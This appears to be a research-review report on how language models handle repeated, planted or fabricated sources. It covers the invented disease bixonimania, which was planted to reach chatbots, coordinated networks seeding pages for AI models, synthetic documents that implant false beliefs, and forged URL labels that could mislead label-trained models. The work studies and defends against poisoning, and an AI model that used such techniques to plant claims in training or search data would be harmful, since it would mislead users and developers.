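A second report should count only if it is independent of the first, but the models responded strongly to a second copy of the text and only weakly to a second source. (Two users with identical tables may have copied each other, so even the first case is not clear evidence of independent agreement.)

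Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, one of their smallest models, to answer as if the repeated table had appeared only once. The training minimised

loss = 0.2 × D(T, S) + 0.8 × D(T, Sᵣ)

Here T is the original model's answer probabilities without repetition, S is the new model's on the same prompt, and Sᵣ is the new model's after one table appears twice. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the loss is zero when all three agree. The first term keeps the new model's answer probabilities close to the original's, and the second penalises changes caused by the repeated table.

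The researchers trained the model on 1,500 pairs with newspapers and private individuals as sources, then tested it on government agencies and social media users, with an added instruction to consider credibility. When a claim with no source appeared twice against a government claim, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. Against social media, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, and the preference for government rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

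This result is promising, but it covers only one small model choosing between two answers in tidy tables. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would also have worked in their setup. Web pages rarely repeat a story so exactly, and nobody has shown that the training works on twenty differently worded versions of the tank story. The training also doesn't teach a model to recognise real agreement. A model that ignored repetition completely might still give too little weight to five people who each witnessed the same event.

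### Tracing, labelling and reporting conflict

Another approach is to identify pages that share an origin before the model reads them. Tang and colleagues recommend that assistants treat pages from one coordinated group as dependent evidence, for example by merging copies and near-identical titles. Title matching alone would miss most of this network's output, because only 14% of the articles they compared had a near-identical title on another account. The researchers found the network mainly by following client names from account to account and looking for coordinated posting. Among 72 accounts checked by a human reviewer, this method had found 92% of the accounts in the network, and 92% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the network.

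They did not test whether merging the pages would improve the answers. Merging would also be harder with folklore, because bloggers who retell the tank story don't post on the same day for the same client. A search tool would have to follow their links and compare distinctive details, as the people who investigated the story did. A live page does still have its links, which training corpora usually discard.

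A simpler remedy is to name the kind of source in the sentence that makes the claim. "Germain ranks himself first on his personal website" is accurate, and readers can judge it without clicking a link. Google's AI Overviews nearly did this in the bicycle case when they attributed the brand's title to commercial promotion. But the system must first identify the source correctly, and many accounts in the Chinese network posed as news outlets or experts. A wrong label could do more harm than no label, because models strongly favour institutional sources.

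A system can also report when its sources disagree, and *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures whether it does. The method splits an answer into claims and checks each one against every retrieved document. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. If four of an answer's six claims are in conflict, the answer scores 4/6. Lower scores are better. A second score measures how evenly the documents are split on a claim. A claim that three documents support and one contradicts scores 1/4.

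The method detected conflicts with 93% accuracy on 2,293 test cases. Getting models to acknowledge conflicts is harder. When Liu and colleagues asked for short reports based on contradictory web pages, detailed instructions to hedge and attribute claims lowered GPT-5.4-Mini's score only from 0.51 to 0.50. The scoring may be part of the problem, because the method may split a fair account of a dispute, such as "A reports X, but B reports Y", into two claims and count both as conflicts.

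Giving the results back to the model worked somewhat better. On the two-answer version of *TruthfulQA*, four models with search improved by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points when they revised their answers after seeing the conflicts. Instructions to weigh the evidence accounted for part of these gains, even without any conflict scores. The feedback also caused some new mistakes. One model had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several documents said chewing was illegal.

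ConflictScore treats all documents as equally reliable, so five copies of a press release count as five supporting documents. It also can't detect a problem when nobody has contradicted the claim. On the first day of the hot-dog test, an answer that repeated Germain's ranking would have scored zero, the best possible score. A system therefore also needs to report when it has found only one source.

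### Corrections made after training

Switching search off would keep planted pages from entering answers through search, but it would also limit the model to what it learned in training. If someone asked about lichens, a model trained before 2024, when researchers published the origin of the 8% figure, might repeat that figure. Live search could find their paper.

Search can also find information that a company would prefer to hide. Tang and colleagues asked the assistants whether two of the network's clients were reliable. One was a stock-advice firm that regulators had penalised, and 19 of the 25 answers about it mentioned the penalty, although the network had published articles defending its clients. ChatGPT's later answers about hot dogs likewise used coverage published after Germain posted the ranking.

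This works only if somebody has published the correction and the query is likely to find it. A lecturer who asks for examples of networks learning the wrong lesson may get only pages that repeat the tank story. The system could then search for whether the story is true, which should be more likely to find the essay that investigated it.

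## How model output returns to the web and the literature

When someone publishes a chatbot's answer, search engines can find it and crawlers can save it for training. A story is hard to trace through this loop because people and models often repeat it in the same words. Two unusually well-documented cases involve a nonsense term and an invented disease. Neither is an anecdote, but their names were odd enough for researchers to search for.

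### A microscope that does not exist

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique. According to Language Hat's *vegetative electron microscopy*, a Russian chemist flagged the term in a paper in November 2022 on PubPeer, a forum where researchers discuss published work. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for research fraud, then searched Google Scholar and found several more examples, mostly in articles with authors from Iran.

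Magazinov suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. "Vegetative" is in the left column, directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so a program reading straight across the page would join them. ZME Science mentions another possible source, two faulty translations from Farsi. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by one dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique.

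Both explanations could be true. Anyone can check the layout of the 1959 article, but the layout doesn't prove that a later author copied the scanned text. Mistranslation better explains the Iranian papers. Several authors could also have mistranslated the phrase separately, so it is weaker evidence of copying than the recipe that called for exactly 23 drops.

Researchers at Queensland University of Technology then tested whether successive language models produced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". GPT-3 did and older models did not, according to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real — it’s not*. GPT-3 had no live search, so the phrase must have come from its weights. The phrase also appeared in Claude 3.5's output, and ZME Science reports that it persisted in GPT-4o.

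The researchers think the phrase probably entered GPT-3 through Common Crawl. This is reasonable, but Common Crawl would be the best guess for almost any odd phrase, since it supplied over 80% of GPT-3's tokens, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI*. The older models were also smaller, so they may not have learned the phrase even if their training text contained it.

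The evidence is weakest for the last step, in which model output enters published papers. The term has appeared in at least 22 papers, and journals have corrected or retracted some of them. ZME Science blames AI, but the chemist's comment dates from November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only on the last day of that month. Some developers had access to GPT-3 before then, but human error seems the more likely cause of the earliest papers' use of the term. Later authors could have taken it from a chatbot, an older paper or a bad translation, and readers couldn't tell which from the published text.

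### A disease that began as a blog post

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how a claim gets into a language model. She invented a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly turns people's eyelids pink after too much exposure to blue light from screens. She mentioned it in a few blog posts and preprints, expecting Common Crawl to collect them, as she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

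| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-March 2024 | The first blog post appears on Medium |
| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini describe the disease as real |
| 26 April 2024 | A preprint server posts the first fake paper |
| 6 May 2024 | The server posts the second |
| 27 November 2024 | The journal *Cureus* publishes an article that cites the second paper |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the article |
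| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports on the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The server withdraws the second paper |

The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), lists four fictional authors: Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep. It describes a program that detects the disease with 92% accuracy, then calls this impressive because "this entire paper is made up". The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and gives some of them skin types Q to Z, though the scale runs from I to VI. Both papers define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is actually green to red.

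The preprints can't have been the source of the first answers, because Copilot and Gemini described the disease 13 days before the first preprint appeared, when only the blog posts were online. Some accounts of the case make this order unclear. Kumar (2026), in *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot*, dates "the paper" to 15 March, apparently meaning the blog post. NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition* mentions the two papers but not the blog posts.

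NDTV also says the admission that everything was made up comes at the start of the papers, but in the first preprint it is in the results section. Neither abstract contains it, so a person or search system that read only the abstracts would have missed the clearest warning.

### Search or training?

Nobody has established how the fabricated disease got into the chatbots' answers. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* attributes the answers to training data, but it gives no evidence, and its text is labeled as AI-generated.

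The first answers are much more likely to have come from live search than from training. Copilot could search the web, and it described the disease about four weeks after the first blog post, which left very little time to crawl the post, train a model on it and release the model. Perplexity, a chatbot built around search, gave the disease's prevalence as one person in 90,000, the figure in the first preprint's abstract. The match is good evidence that the answer drew on the preprint or a copy of it, but it doesn't establish whether the figure came through search or training.

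Osmanovic Thunström kept getting such answers into 2025, by which time developers could have trained models on the fake pages. Asking the same questions with search switched off would have helped show whether the answers came from training or from search, but she does not describe doing this.

Some of the answers are also weaker evidence than others. A chatbot may answer as if a made-up disease were real, so Copilot could have called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" without drawing on any source. Gemini's answer that blue light causes the disease is stronger evidence, unless the question had already mentioned blue light. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that some of the team's questions did.

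The best evidence comes from conversations in which Osmanovic Thunström described symptoms without naming the disease. The chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. After she ruled these out and talked about screens and blue-light glasses, they eventually suggested bixonimania. The experiment shows that chatbots could offer the diagnosis unprompted, but she does not say how many conversations ended this way.

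### The journal article and the clean-up

*Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reports a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes. One sentence in its discussion calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light, and cites the second preprint. The study's measurements did not depend on this claim.

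NDTV suggests that citations like this one come from researchers relying on AI-generated references. That is plausible, but the authors could also have found the preprint through an ordinary search for blue light and eyelids. Either way, they probably didn't read it closely.

Osmanovic Thunström believes the article made the chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. This would be circular sourcing, which predates chatbots, but she doesn't report comparing their answers from before and after the article. The fake sources had cited each other from the start. The first preprint's reference list includes a Medium post by a "Bixonimania Research Foundation", labelled "Fictional Reference".

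*Cureus* retracted the article after 16 months. The retraction notice, published under the authors' names as Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2026), *Retraction*, cites three irrelevant references as the reason, including one to "a fictitious disease". The authors disagree with the decision. The notice does not name the disease, so someone searching for "bixonimania" could find a copy of the article and miss the notice. Eleven days later, the server withdrew the second preprint, now listed as Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), *Withdrawn*. According to Smithsonian magazine, the first is also gone.

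The chatbots' answers changed at around the same time. Kumar writes that many of them "immediately updated their database" after the *Nature* report and began telling users that the disease was fictional. A simpler explanation is that live search had started to find news stories about the hoax. Google told reporters that Gemini's earlier answers came from an older model, so a newer model may also explain part of the change.

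### Characters that keep coming back

Models also invent details, some of which recur. For *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked each of a range of models 30 times for a fictional expert, such as a marine biologist or the lead author of a made-up paper. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne 93% of the time. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez about two-thirds of the time, and often paired her with a Marcus Chen when asked for two scientists. OpenAI's models most often used Elara Voss, though never in more than about a quarter of answers.

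Writers had already noticed some of these characters. Brzozowski and Chung cite the journalist Max Read, who found Elara Voss in more than 60 books on Amazon and no trace of the name before language models, and the blogger Guillaume Laforge, who found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in a collection of science-fiction book descriptions. If models trained on text like this, they are partly repeating the names they appear to invent.

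Later versions of Claude used the name Elena Vasquez less often, and it appeared in only 6% and 10% of answers from the newest two. Brzozowski and Chung take this as a sign that the developer suppressed the name on purpose. Ordinary changes in training could have had the same effect.

The clearest evidence that one model's invention can pass into another is Dr. Elena Rodriguez, a name Claude often used for invented characters in the past. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) examined models that Slocum and colleagues had trained on synthetic documents containing false claims about subjects such as cake baking, drug approval and Roman concrete. A Claude model had written the documents and repeatedly named Elena Rodriguez as the expert. She chaired a drug-approval committee in one set and studied ancient building materials in another. She appeared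 in 25% to 56% of the documents in four of the five sets, although she had nothing to do with the claims the researchers wanted to implant.

To find out what the training had left behind, Brzozowski and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with the original while generating text. They scored each possible next token as

score = (1 + β) ln p(fine-tuned) − β ln p(original)

With β = 1, the setting they used, a token's weight is its squared probability in the fine-tuned model divided by its probability in the original model. Suppose a common word has a probability of 20% in both models, while "Elena" has 4% in the fine-tuned model and 0.1% in the original. The common word gets a weight of 0.2²/0.2 = 0.2, and "Elena" gets 0.04²/0.001 = 1.6. The method makes "Elena" eight times as likely as the common word, although the fine-tuned model on its own would produce the common word five times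 as often. A further rule excludes tokens that have a very low probability in the fine-tuned model.

The researchers gave four models, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, either an empty prompt or a single word such as "The" or "In", to avoid suggesting a subject. The name Elena Rodriguez appeared in 14% to 48% of the texts in the four sets where it was common. The models also repeatedly produced the figure 47% in texts on unrelated subjects, including drug approval, computer code and Roman concrete. Such a number could spread further than a name because readers are less likely to notice it recurring.

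The experiment demonstrates each step from the generated documents to the trained models, but its rates are weak evidence of what happens in everyday use, because the training focused on one subject and the method deliberately exaggerates whatever the training changed. In the cake-baking set, Elena Rodriguez appeared in 0.5% of the documents but in 49% of the generated texts, so her frequency in the output is a poor guide to her frequency in the training text.

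### Invented papers and who cites them

Some of these characters now have publication lists. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo, an open research repository, for two journal titles that had appeared beside the invented names. They found 1,655 records attributed to these journals, with DOIs from Zenodo. Neither title is listed in Crossref's register. The records have publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but the DOI registry's timestamps show that 99% were registered in March and April 2026.

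Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, just ahead of Liam Chen with 74. Brzozowski and Chung point out that they searched by journal, not by author. But they had picked the journals from material found by searching for the invented names, so it isn't surprising that she appeared at all. Real people are also called Elena Vasquez, and the evidence for fabrication comes more from the journals and the dates than from her name.

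Few people seem to rely on these records so far. As of May 2026, Semantic Scholar, a large academic search engine, had indexed none of them, and Brzozowski and Chung found that real papers were not yet citing them. They also describe a ResearchGate profile that lists 35 papers on unrelated subjects, some with the invented names as co-authors, and has no citations. But any index that collects DOI records could pick up the Zenodo papers, and a search tool that relies on such an index could then present them as evidence.

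That makes bixonimania the only case here in which a journal article demonstrably cited an invented source, and people had planted it on purpose. Osmanovic Thunström mentions reports that fabricated references are multiplying in academic papers. A fabricated reference becomes part of the loop when a later author copies it without looking for the original, as people did with the citations for the spinach story. Counts of fabricated references don't measure how often this copying happens.

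Fake papers are easier to catch than fake stories because they come with records to check. An index could compare the claimed publication date with the registration date and look up the journal. In the Zenodo search, DOIs from the publisher distinguished six genuine papers from the rest. These checks would not work on blog posts. They would probably also flag some honest authors who upload old work from small journals, so it would be better to use them to choose records for a person to check than to delete records.

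### A calculation of the loop

A simple calculation shows how published answers could change what later models learn. It is an illustration, and the numbers are not estimates.

Suppose every passage on a question either tells a legend or denies it, and let p be the share that tells it. In each round, new passages replace all the old ones. Models write a share s of the new passages and always give the likeliest answer, as greedy decoding does. People write the rest and tell the legend as often as before. If p is above one half, every model tells the legend, and if it is below one half, every model denies it:

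new p = (1 − s)p + s, if p is above 0.5

new p = (1 − s)p, if p is below 0.5

The models increase the share of whichever version is already more common. With p = 0.6 and s = 0.3, the legend's share rises to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.72, and in the next round to 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 = 0.804. If it starts at 0.4, it falls to 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.

If models instead repeat the legend as often as their training text does, the new share is (1 − s)p + sp, which equals p. Model-written text then leaves the share unchanged on average, however much of it there is, though the share could still drift by chance if there are only a few passages. The table also includes sampling at a temperature of 0.5, which exaggerates the majority less than greedy decoding does, and models that repeat the legend every time because users ask for an example rather than a fact-check.

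| How models answer, with s = 0.3 | From 0.6, after one and two rounds | From 0.4, after one and two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest answer | 0.72, 0.80 | 0.28, 0.20 |
| In proportion to the text | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.40 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 0.63, 0.66 | 0.37, 0.34 |
| Always the legend | 0.72, 0.80 | 0.58, 0.71 |

The last row may be the most realistic for anecdotes, since people usually want them as illustrations and models often go along with such requests, as they did with the teachers' requests. In that case, a legend could become more common even if most writers reject it.

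Several assumptions make the loop look stronger than it probably is. Old pages usually stay online. If each round adds only a tenth to the existing text and replaces nothing, greedy models raise the share from 0.6 to about 0.61 instead of 0.72. Developers may also filter out some model-written text or remove near-copies of it. Model output that describes the story as unconfirmed adds to neither side.

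People who check the story can also slow the loop. Suppose they write a share c of the new passages and always deny the legend. When the legend's share p is above one half, its new share is (1 − s − c)p + s. With s = 0.3 and c = 0.2, a legend at 0.6 stays at 0.6. With c = 0.4, it falls to 0.48, and in the next round the models stop repeating it and it falls to 0.14. In this calculation, the checkers have to write more than the models do to bring a majority legend below one half. In practice they may need to write much less, because a search engine can rank one good debunking above a hundred retellings.

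Until early 2026, almost every page about the disease bixonimania was fake. News coverage then produced many denials within a few days, and the chatbots switched to saying the disease wasn't real.

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is harder to explain this way. Correct names for electron microscopy are far more common, so a model choosing the most likely wording overall should never produce it. The model presumably produced it in contexts resembling the few papers that contained it, where it was the most likely continuation. For an anecdote, the relevant p is likewise its share of the passages that resemble the user's request, which could be very different from its share of the whole web.

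## Whether recording the source of training text helps

A page that repeats a chatbot's answer looks like any other page once developers have reduced it to plain text. If they kept its web address and date, a model might learn which sources to trust, and people might trace an answer to its origin more easily. Experiments show that models can learn to favour one source over another and that including web addresses can make training more efficient, but few measured whether the models repeat fewer falsehoods.

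### What plain text leaves out

Developers usually have the web addresses of their training documents, because Common Crawl supplies them and many corpora keep them in a separate field. Standard pretraining leaves that field out of the training text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. Without addresses, pretraining treats a meme with the line "Tim doesn't cook anymore" and a biography of Cook as the same kind of document.

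*MAPLE* (2026), a study of news text, notes that a page's web address often reveals its country and outlet. The same paper suggests that publication dates would let a model identify which president a page refers to. Dates could also show that a correction came after the text it corrects, information that was unavailable to the models in Gracia's test on EU law.

A web address in the training text can act as a signal, like the heading "AI myths" in the earlier example. A model may learn that a website on the history of computing usually denies the tank story while most other sites tell it. But users don't put a web address in front of their questions, and without one the best prediction is still the version most sites tell. The model will repeat the history site's denial instead only if it has also learned that the site is more trustworthy than the others.

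### Learning which source to believe

Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested whether a model can learn from its training text which sources are reliable. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots from two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about what each chatbot does. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unattributed descriptions, each agreeing with one of the outlets. They then asked the model about the other 20, for which it had seen only the conflicting reports.

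When the unattributed text always agreed with TechNews, the model gave TechNews's version for 98% of the new chatbots. When it agreed three times out of four, the figure was 92%. When the outlets were equally reliable, it was 60%, fairly close to the expected 50%. The model had evidently learned which outlet to follow and applied this to subjects where it had no other evidence. However, this test only required the model to recall a description. The researchers also tried to get models to *act* on the more reliable outlet's descriptions, but the early results were inconclusive.

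A source's record of accuracy can also change how much a model learns from its later statements. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, used random six-letter tags in place of outlets so that the model could not rely on prior knowledge of them. For example, the reliable tag might be "qwerty" and the unreliable one "zxcvbn". In the first round of fine-tuning, the model reads "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", meaning that "xyz" is an alias for Cleopatra, and a separate statement that xyz was a queen. It also reads "zxcvbn abc Socrates", but the other facts it reads about abc, such as having lived in the UK, are false of Socrates.

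In the second round, the model reads new aliases with either tag and no further facts. If it reads "zxcvbn qwe Curie" and treats the statement as true, it should answer that qwe was a scientist. The model used new statements with the reliable tag more than those with the unreliable one, a difference the researchers call "small but significant". The difference first became noticeable in models with a billion weights. It grew with model size and as the tags more accurately indicated which statements were consistent with the other facts.

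The model learned to predict statements with either tag equally well, but it used them differently afterwards. This suggests that a model could learn to repeat what an unreliable source publishes without fully treating it as true. But when the researchers asked directly whom each alias stood for, the model did better on statements with a tag it had never seen before than on those with the reliable tag, which they could not explain. The effect may come partly from the model discounting the unreliable source. That would help a developer limit the influence of unverified anecdotes from sources known to be unreliable, but the model would not discount claims from an unknown blog.

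These experiments may also explain why Slocum and colleagues found that credible names in their synthetic documents made no difference. All their documents supported the same false claim, so the model could not learn from them that some names were more reliable than others.

In both experiments, a "reliable" source was one that agreed with the rest of the training text. On the web, a source can meet that standard because other sites copy it. If fifty sites reprint a company's press releases, the company's site will agree with most of the training text about its products. Likewise, any textbook that repeated Vernon Ahmadjian's figure for lichens would look reliable. A model that learns reliability this way is vulnerable to circular sourcing because it has no independent way to check what most sources say.

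### Formal writing and the majority

Without labels, a model may use the style of a text as a clue to its reliability. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, written in different styles. A newspaper-style text might give a person's birthplace as Nanjing, while a text beginning "Once upon a time" gives it as Paris. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on both versions and measured how often it gave the first version a higher probability than the second. A model with no preference would score 50%.

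| First style against second | How often the model favoured the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |
| Correct spelling against poor spelling | 59.5% |

The preference for newspaper style over novels persisted when the test sentences were written like a novel, so the model was not simply matching styles. In a separate comparison, the preference for newspapers over social media was stronger in larger models.

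Li and colleagues think that models learn to favor the features of texts that tend to agree with other texts. To test this, they began some texts with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper, and varied how many other texts supported each newspaper's claims. The model came to favor the newspapers whose claims had more support. It did the same when the sources were volumes of a single publication and support depended on whether the volume number was above or below 1,000. The researchers could also undo the model's original preference for newspaper style over novel style. The preference disappeared when additional texts supported the claims in each style equally, and it reversed when nine in ten supported the novel-style claims.

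Marketing copy can have both of the features that made Li's models favour a text. A press release is usually well spelled and written like a news story, and other sites reprint it, while a customer's complaint on a forum may have neither feature. Style is also easy to imitate, especially now that a language model can turn rough notes into a polished article in seconds.

The effect is modest. A score of 64% is only 14 points above chance, and it comes from fine-tuning on invented biographies. The study did not test press releases. The preference may also be sensible on average, since newspapers probably contain fewer errors about people's birthplaces than novels do. It becomes a problem when someone uses the style without doing the checking that usually goes with it. For most anecdotes, style may not matter much, because there is no competing account for the model to prefer.

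More pretraining doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which a model is given examples of obviously true claims and obviously false ones, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". It then has to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that judges claims by whether they sound true will do badly. As pretraining continued, models switched back and forth between tracking truth and tracking plausibility, without steadily improving.

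### The reputations models already have

Models pick up the reputations of famous outlets. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) gave image-reading models screenshots of news articles, changing only the name at the top, and asked whether this was a credible news source. The main model's odds of answering "yes" were about 550 to 1 in favour when the name was *The New York Times* and about 100 to 1 against when it was the *National Enquirer*. Its ranking of the eight outlets broadly matched professional ratings, with a correlation of 0.88, though with so few outlets the true correlation could be much lower. The model also rated the *Daily Mail* too highly. When a trusted name appeared above an article full of warning signs, the model's answer tended to follow the name.

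Models do worse when a test separates a source's reliability from its fame. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that newer and larger models are better at judging claims, but not at judging sources. According to a summary in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), the models distinguished reliable sources from unreliable ones at close to chance, and popularity influenced them about twice as much as reliability. One proposed explanation is that a model can judge a claim by reasoning, but judging a source requires specific knowledge that training may not provide.

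People have written a great deal about the *National Enquirer*, so a model can learn the paper's reputation from ordinary text. Hardly anyone writes about the reliability of a small company's blog. To learn anything about such a blog's record, a model probably has to see which pages came from it, so developers would need to keep the pages' web addresses with the text.

### Training with the address attached

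Gao and colleagues call their method MeCo, for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". For the first 90% of training, each document begins with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model isn't trained to predict this line, because only the document's tokens count towards the loss. The last 10% of training uses documents without addresses, so that the model also works when a user doesn't supply one. A model trained without this last stage averaged 50.3% on ten benchmarks when given no addresses, compared with 55.7% for a standard model.

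The researchers trained models with 1.6 billion weights and compared MeCo with standard training, stricter filtering, and training on 50% more text. The ten benchmarks included *TruthfulQA*, which tests for common misconceptions.

| Training method | Average of ten benchmarks | *TruthfulQA* |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 160 billion tokens | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| Standard, with stricter filtering | 56.0% | 37.8% |
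| Standard, 240 billion tokens | 56.7% | 37.8% |
| MeCo, 160 billion tokens | 56.7% | 38.5% |

MeCo matched the average score of standard training with a third less text and almost no extra computation. Its improvement on *TruthfulQA* is the closest thing to evidence about truthfulness, but the evidence is weak. Adding ordinary text or filtering more strictly produced most of the gain, and the researchers trained each model only once. Hints in the answer choices can also inflate scores on this test.

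Gao and colleagues could also steer the finished model by putting a web address before the question. On a test of common sense, it scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Invented addresses such as "factquizmaster.com" could help too. The model had apparently learned to associate some kinds of site with correct answers. A user could use such an address to ask for an answer in the style of a careful reference work, but if most reference works in the corpus repeat the tank story, this would make the model more likely to repeat it.

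When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a meaningless code, the average score stayed at 56.7%. The model evidently benefits from a marker of which documents share a site, even without the site's name. It may learn which groups are useful and give them more weight, as the experiments with random tags suggest, or it may organise its training text better without learning anything about quality. The researchers mention both explanations but did not test which is right.

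A site's name can also be too broad a label. MeCo used only the domain, such as "en.wikipedia.org", and the full address gave about the same score. The full address could matter more for blogs. Almira Osmanovic Thunström published the first post about her invented disease on Medium, where huge numbers of people write, so the domain would have given a model almost no information about the post's author.

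### Which labels help, and with what

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared three kinds of label on models with 1.5 billion weights: the page's full URL, a score for its educational quality, and its topic and format. Only URLs sped up training. With five worked examples in the prompt, a model trained with URLs on 60 billion tokens matched the average score of a standard model trained on 100 billion. Adding quality scores to the URLs removed the benefit.

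The advantage nearly vanished when the prompt contained no examples, with an average of 46.9% against 46.7% for the standard model. A 2025 study by Higuchi and colleagues, which Fan and colleagues cite, found that labels used in training help only when the prompt is long enough to reveal what kind of text it is, and that they can do harm when the prompt is short. Most people who ask a chatbot about an anecdote type one short question. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce MeCo's gains, possibly because they used different data, models and tests. *Beyond URLs* (2025) examines a wider range of labels and where to place them, so it may be too early to conclude that only addresses help.

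None of Fan's nine benchmarks measured truthfulness. The closest test asked GPT-4o to score short passages on health and history for correctness, coherence and two other qualities. The researchers generated some of these passages by exaggerating the effect of the label:

score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

Each possible next token gets a score of this kind. At γ = 1 the model writes as it normally would with the label, and higher values strengthen the label's effect. With γ = 1.5, the labels generally improved the ratings, but they did not guarantee accuracy. Asked to continue a sentence about what Paris is known for, with the address of a medical news site as the label, the model credited the city with the discovery of insulin and the X-ray. Researchers discovered insulin in Toronto and X-rays in Würzburg. With a label for fashion blogs and γ = 2,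 the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because of "his taste in makeup". In both examples, the label changed the subject and style of the text, and the model's factual claims changed to match.

In a 2024 paper on how much knowledge a model can store, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li mixed invented biographies with unrelated text, which stood in for the junk on the web. According to Gao and colleagues, putting a special token before each biography helped the model memorise more of them. Allen-Zhu and Li argued that the token helped the model recognise the high-quality source, and that domain names should do the same for web pages. They measured how much the model remembered, and a label that helps a model memorise a site's contents will also help it memorise the site's legends. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model would be more likely to repeat a true account than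 a false one.

*MAPLE* tested questions whose answers vary by place. It found that keeping addresses and locations with news text during pretraining gave a modest but consistent benefit beyond that of adding the same labels only to the question. Labels suit such questions because each answer is correct somewhere, but whether the tank experiment happened doesn't depend on location.

At least one released model has used such labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes putting each document's content type, language, domain and source before its text. The stated aim was to learn more from the same data and train faster.

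### Labels that mark text as false

Developers could go further and label documents by reliability instead of origin. In the closest test, Slocum and colleagues marked their synthetic documents as false, which weakened belief only in the most implausible claims. When they instead put the false account itself before each document, marked it as false and trained the model to pretend that it was true, the training no longer implanted the belief effectively. This may be because the model could then predict the document from the preceding text without changing its beliefs as much. To do this for ordinary web pages, someone would have to identify each legend in advance and write it out.

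Training on reliable labels can also teach a model to follow a label when it is wrong. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion weights on multiple-choice questions in which the note "(Reward: 5)" always marked the right option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option for 97% to 100% of the questions in a common-sense test. Without the note, the models still got most questions right, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. The models came to depend on the note even when it consisted of nonsense words, and this dependence grew sharply with the note's reliability during training.

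The result is a reason to control who can write the labels, although pretraining on web pages is a different task and a site's address would never be as good a guide as that note. Anyone can begin a web page with the line "URL: en.wikipedia.org", and a model trained on such lines might treat the page as an encyclopaedia article. Fan and colleagues enclosed their labels in two special tokens, which should be harder to fake if developers prevent ordinary text from producing them.

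Labels added later, in the prompt, have had mixed results. They worked almost perfectly in Gracia's side-by-side test. But in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), marking a search result's reliability as "Low" reduced how often models adopted it only from 81.9% to 78.0%.

### Teaching a model to name its source

If a model could cite the document it learned a story from, readers could check that document. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to teach this by giving every training document a code. They built 100,000 documents, each combining facts from the biographies of two to four invented people. Each code joined the first three letters of those people's surnames. For example, a document that mentioned Lora Johnston's employer and facts about three other people had the code "bro-goo-aus-joh".

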